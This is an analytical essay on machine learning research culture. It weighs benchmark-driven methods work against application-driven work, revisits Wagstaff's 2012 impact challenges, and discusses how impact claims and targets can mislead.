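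Hardt accepts nearly every criticism of benchmarks, including that they narrow research goals, invite gaming and often fail to predict real-world performance. He defends them because they have ranked models reliably. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to be as different as possible from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Developers could therefore test an idea with little compute on the tiny images of CIFAR-10 and scale it up only if it worked.

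Hardt thinks this reliability is now in danger. A language model may have seen the test questions during training, and rankings that combine many tasks are less stable. Models are also becoming too capable for people to grade. The best evidence for benchmarks therefore comes from image recognition in the 2010s, and the evidence is weaker for the models that attract the most attention today.

Another argument for benchmarks is that general methods prove useful in ways nobody foresaw. When the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was introduced in 2017, its inventors tested it mainly on translation benchmarks. Nobody could have told a reviewer then how many patients it would help. By 2025, Penda Health was using a language model in its Nairobi clinics.

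Field trials are also slow and expensive. The Swedish mammography trial took about five years from its first participants to its final results, and the Kenyan trial was too small to detect a modest benefit even with nearly 10,000 patients. If 1,000 papers needed trials of that size each year, researchers would have to recruit almost 10 million patients annually, and many trials would end without a clear answer.

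### The case for impact

Wagstaff's complaint is narrower than these arguments suggest. It concerns research between theory and application, where papers present a new algorithm with experiments that have no connection to anyone's problem. Wagstaff did not object to theory, and wrote that it can be as inspired by real problems as applied work. Wagstaff's minimum request was that a paper explain what its gain means for the original problem, and doing so doesn't require a trial.

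Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024), in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, argue that starting from real problems also produces better machine learning. They contrast "methods-driven" research, which designs algorithms to do well on standard benchmarks, with "application-driven" research, which designs them for a particular use. In their view, both contribute, but methods-driven research dominates. Researchers cited just three of its standard datasets and testbeds 26,000 times in total in 2023.

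Two tasks that look the same on a benchmark can have different requirements in practice. Mapping land use from satellite images and identifying animals in photographs are both image classification. But land-use maps cover huge areas, so the amount of computation matters, while ecologists need to know the uncertainty of each identification to account for it in their population models. Rolnick and colleagues report that in many satellite problems a random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, works better than highly regarded vision models.

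Standard test procedures can also mislead. If researchers split satellite images at random, a field in the test set may lie next to a field in the training set and look almost identical. The model then scores far better than it would in a region absent from its training data. Rolnick and colleagues recommend holding out whole areas for testing instead.

They also answer the argument about unforeseen uses by pointing out that applied work has them too. Researchers developed Fourier Neural Operators to solve equations for fluid flow, and the method now also helps to sharpen climate data and predict the properties of materials. The U-Net first appeared outside the usual machine learning conferences. Its inventors built it to outline structures in biomedical images, and developers later used it in image generators. These examples show that applied work can spread as widely as general work. They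 don't show which is the better investment, because nobody has counted how often each kind spreads.

Medicine offers an example of what can go wrong when research is disconnected from practice. In *Machine learning for healthcare that matters*, Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues (2024), including Wagstaff, point out that researchers published several hundred predictive models for COVID-19, but reviewers found only a handful promising enough for use in hospitals. Balagopalan and colleagues distinguish machine learning *on* healthcare data, which uses medicine as a source of interesting problems, from machine learning *for* healthcare, which starts from what patients and clinicians need.

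### Should authors have to defend their claims?

Many papers on general methods still mention a benefit to society in their introduction. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) calls these "social claims" and argues that authors should have to support them. Authors usually offer only a benchmark score as evidence, and nobody holds them responsible if the benefit never appears.

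One objection is that computer scientists aren't trained to judge social effects. Kou and colleagues reply that authors can do something without doing everything or becoming social scientists. Another objection is that a duty to consider social effects would restrict free inquiry. Kou and colleagues answer with the example of AIDS activists in the 1980s, who objected to trials that recruited only very similar patients. Scientists kept the traditional kind of trial but also accepted as valid a second kind, closer to ordinary clinical practice.

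Authors could also avoid the duty by deleting the claims. Kou and colleagues say this wouldn't work, because funders, reviewers and the public would still assume that the research is useful. Their argument is convincing for a paper on diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays, for example, but less so for a proof about how quickly an algorithm converges, since it's unclear what claim the authors would have to defend. Kou and colleagues also concede that nobody can yet trace a particular harm to a sentence in a general research paper.

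### What papers report

The survey of ICML 2011 found one paper in 148 that interpreted its results in the domain's terms. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes a closer reading of 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS, another leading conference, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The researchers annotated more than 3,500 sentences. Only 15% of the papers explained how their project connected to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible negative effects. The annotators' agreement was substantial but not perfect, so some judgements were debatable. Highly cited papers show what the field admires and may differ from typical ones.

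More recent counts cover fields that exist to help people:

- *Incentives Of EdTech* (2026) reviewed about 200 papers on language technology for education. In 162 of them (79.4%), the authors presented a system that no real user ever got. Only 9.8% reported a genuine deployment.
- *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) examined 112 papers on using AI agents for social good. It found 46 that were purely conceptual and 33 that used only simulations. Another 23 reported a small-scale test and five a field deployment.

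Both reviews say that research can be worthwhile before anyone deploys it. They are concerned that the papers promise benefits in classrooms or communities but rarely explain how the system would get there. The counts measure deployment, which is a stricter test than Wagstaff's, so they can't show whether more papers now interpret their results.

Benchmarks for AI agents have similar gaps. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help check 1,304 benchmark papers against six criteria for government use, such as realistic tasks and figures for cost and fairness. None met all six. Most of these benchmarks were not designed for governments, which makes the result less damning, but an official choosing a system would still have no complete test.

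NeurIPS asks authors in its checklist about the positive and negative societal impacts of their work. Authors may answer that the question does not apply, and the conference expects many papers to be foundational, according to its guidelines. Answers can also contain little about impact. For example, *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) tests models that predict how long it takes for an event such as death to occur, but its checklist entry on societal impact only describes its benchmark analysis.

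### Publication and careers

Researchers have good reason to stop at benchmark results, because reviewers often object to applied papers. Rolnick and colleagues list the common objections: the datasets are unfamiliar, the use is too narrow, the method is too simple, or it can't be new because someone would surely have tried anything that worked so well. Reviewers sometimes treat all of agriculture or healthcare as a niche.

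Applied researchers also publish less, because they may spend years collecting data and earning a partner's trust. Hiring committees often don't know how to assess them. Balagopalan and colleagues add that a master's or doctoral student may not have time for a project that takes several years and might fail. They want journals to publish lessons from failed projects and funders to pay for the work that follows a promising first result.

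Rewarding deployment can create problems of its own. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) examines conference tracks for socially useful work. These tracks accept various kinds of papers, but the surest way to score well is to invent a new method and deploy it in the same project. Wilder and Zhou argue that this incentive harms the organisations researchers are trying to help.

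Suppose a food bank wants to know which families to phone first. A standard model with five variables would be enough, and a volunteer could maintain it in a spreadsheet. A research team that needs a new method to get published may instead build a complicated neural network or persuade the food bank to work on a different problem. When the students on the team graduate, nobody can maintain the system.

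Wilder and Zhou would give separate credit for a new method that could plausibly change practice, for helping a partner use existing tools well, and for finding out whether better predictions led to better outcomes. The Wisconsin study of school dropout did the last of these. It introduced no new system, but any school district thinking of buying one can learn from it. Wilder and Zhou also want researchers to compare their models with predictions from a single variable, and reviewers not to count it against a paper when those simpler predictions are nearly as good.

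They ask for more rigour when researchers do deploy something. Authors should say whether a test is a pilot, which can show that a system is workable but not that it is effective. Before a randomised trial, they should publish their analysis plan and calculate the smallest effect the trial could detect. If they measure something convenient, such as whether people listen to health messages, they should give evidence that listening improves health.

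Comparing results before and after a launch can be misleading if the results were already changing. Suppose the share of patients who keep their appointments is 50%, 52%, 54% and 56% in the four quarters before a clinic adopts a reminder system, and 57%, 58%, 59% and 60% in the four quarters after. The average rises by 5.5 points, from 53% to 58.5%. But if the earlier trend had continued, the later average would have been 61%, which is 2.5 points higher than it was with the system.

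### Wagstaff's six challenges today

None of the six Impact Challenges that Wagstaff set the field in 2012 names a technique or a benchmark.

| Challenge | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A law passed or legal decision made that relies on a machine learning analysis | Arguably met |
| $100 million saved through better decisions | Arguably met |
| A conflict between nations averted through high-quality translation | Not attributable |
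| A 50% reduction in cybersecurity break-ins through machine learning defences | Not met |
| A human life saved through a recommended diagnosis or intervention | Very probably met |
| A 10% improvement in one country's Human Development Index | Not met |

When judges in New York City decide whether to release a defendant before trial, they can see a statistical model's estimate of how likely the defendant is to return to court. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it isn't the deciding factor. Whether such decisions "rely" on the score is a matter of interpretation.

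In 2024 the US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover $1 billion in cheque fraud in a year, ten times Wagstaff's figure. But this is the Treasury's own account, and it doesn't show how much investigators would have recovered without the software.

**Conflict.** Machine translation now works well for many language pairs with few bilingual speakers, so the technical part of this challenge is largely complete. There is no well-documented case of it preventing a war. To establish one, historians would have to show that the countries would otherwise have fought and that a human interpreter could not have cleared up the misunderstanding.

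**Break-ins.** Verizon's 2025 review of security incidents counted 12,195 confirmed breaches, the most in any edition. The number depends partly on which organisations share data with Verizon, but nothing suggests that break-ins have halved. Machine learning may still have prevented many others. If it blocked half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the number of such attacks tripled, break-ins would still rise by 50%.

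**Lives.** The trials in Sweden and Kenya did not establish that AI saved lives. Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial of 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan, which Lin and colleagues published in 2024. Software read the patients' electrocardiograms and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with warnings had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group, or about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The confidence interval only just excluded no effect. No one can identify the patients the warnings saved, but it would be surprising if hospitals using such systems had saved none.

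The Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a country scores 0.70 on all three parts. To raise each score by 10%, it would need about 4.5 more years of life expectancy, a tenth more schooling and 59% more income per person. No machine learning system has produced a gain like that in any country. The United Nations Development Programme reported in 2025 that the index was rising more slowly worldwide than at any time since 1990, excluding the pandemic years.

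Balagopalan and colleagues proposed four new challenges for health. One is to halve the gap in maternal mortality between Black and white patients at an American urban hospital. Another is to keep a model that predicts when patients will deteriorate at 95% of its original performance for ten years. A third is to deploy a chest X-ray model with significant clinical benefit in three countries in sub-Saharan Africa. The fourth is a "second opinion" language model that doctors consult regularly across several health systems, with more than 90% satisfied. Penda's AI Consult resembles the fourth, but it ran in a single company's clinics, and the physicians who rated its alerts were not the clinicians who used it.

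### How impact targets can go wrong

A challenge can be worded so that a harmful result counts as success. Kou and colleagues mention Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. The police had obtained a warrant, so the case arguably meets Wagstaff's first challenge. Similarly, a hospital could halve the gap in maternal mortality between Black and white mothers without saving anybody. If 50 Black mothers and 15 white mothers die per 100,000 births, the gap is 35. It falls to 17.5 if deaths among Black mothers drop to 32.5, but also if deaths among white mothers rise to 32.5.

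Dollar targets are easier to meet by serving richer people. A system that raises incomes by 10% is worth $73 a year to someone who lives on $2 a day and $7,300 a year to someone who earns $73,000. To be worth $100 million a year, it would have to help about 1.4 million people at the lower income or 13,700 at the higher one. Medical data create a similar bias. Balagopalan and colleagues note that researchers rely heavily on a few public datasets, which mostly describe patients of large institutions in affluent places.

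Researchers can also use the word "impact" for a proxy. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) scores chatbots on 809 measures of whether they support or undermine people's wellbeing. A language model plays the user, and another judges the conversation. Across 48,540 conversations with ten models, the chatbots showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of tests for good behaviour and avoided harm in 53.1% of tests for harmful behaviour. In 83.3% of the cases that human experts reviewed, most of them agreed with the judge. This may be a good way to find worrying behaviour before it hurts anyone, but it is an offline metric, because it doesn't measure any real user's wellbeing.

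Benchmarks can also be gamed, as Hardt acknowledges, so gaming is a reason to choose impact measures carefully rather than to prefer accuracy. But a false claim of impact is harder to catch, because anyone can rerun a shared test set, while only people with access to a hospital's records can check how many patients its software helped.

### Each paper or the whole field?

Donoho and Hardt defend benchmarks by pointing to what the whole field has achieved with them. Balagopalan and colleagues also set goals for the whole field, and say no single group has to take one from start to finish. Wagstaff asks more of individual papers, as do Kou and colleagues. Much of the dispute is about whether each paper should be judged by its impact, or only the field as a whole.

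Judging each paper separately by its impact could be a mistake. Suppose 1,000 papers each have a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a method worth $1 billion. On average each is worth $1 million, although about 999 of them will turn out to be worth nothing. If nobody can tell in advance which one will succeed, a conference that demanded evidence of impact would probably reject the successful paper along with the rest.

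But this argument assumes that somebody will turn the successful method into something people use. If that work is hard to publish and doesn't lead to jobs, the chance of it happening is lower than one in 1,000, and more benchmark papers won't raise it much. The counts of deployed systems don't show whether too few people do this work. One deployment for every eight undeployed systems might be enough if the deployed ones draw on the others, but wasteful if they don't. To find out, researchers would have to trace which published methods the deployed systems use.

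The calculation also doesn't justify claiming an untested benefit. A conference could ask for evidence in proportion to the claim. A paper claiming only that its method ranks higher on a benchmark would need the benchmark and a count of each kind of error. A paper claiming that its method would help a clinic would also need the base rate and the costs at which the method beats current practice. Only a paper claiming that its method has helped patients would need a trial, or a comparison that allows for what would have happened anyway.
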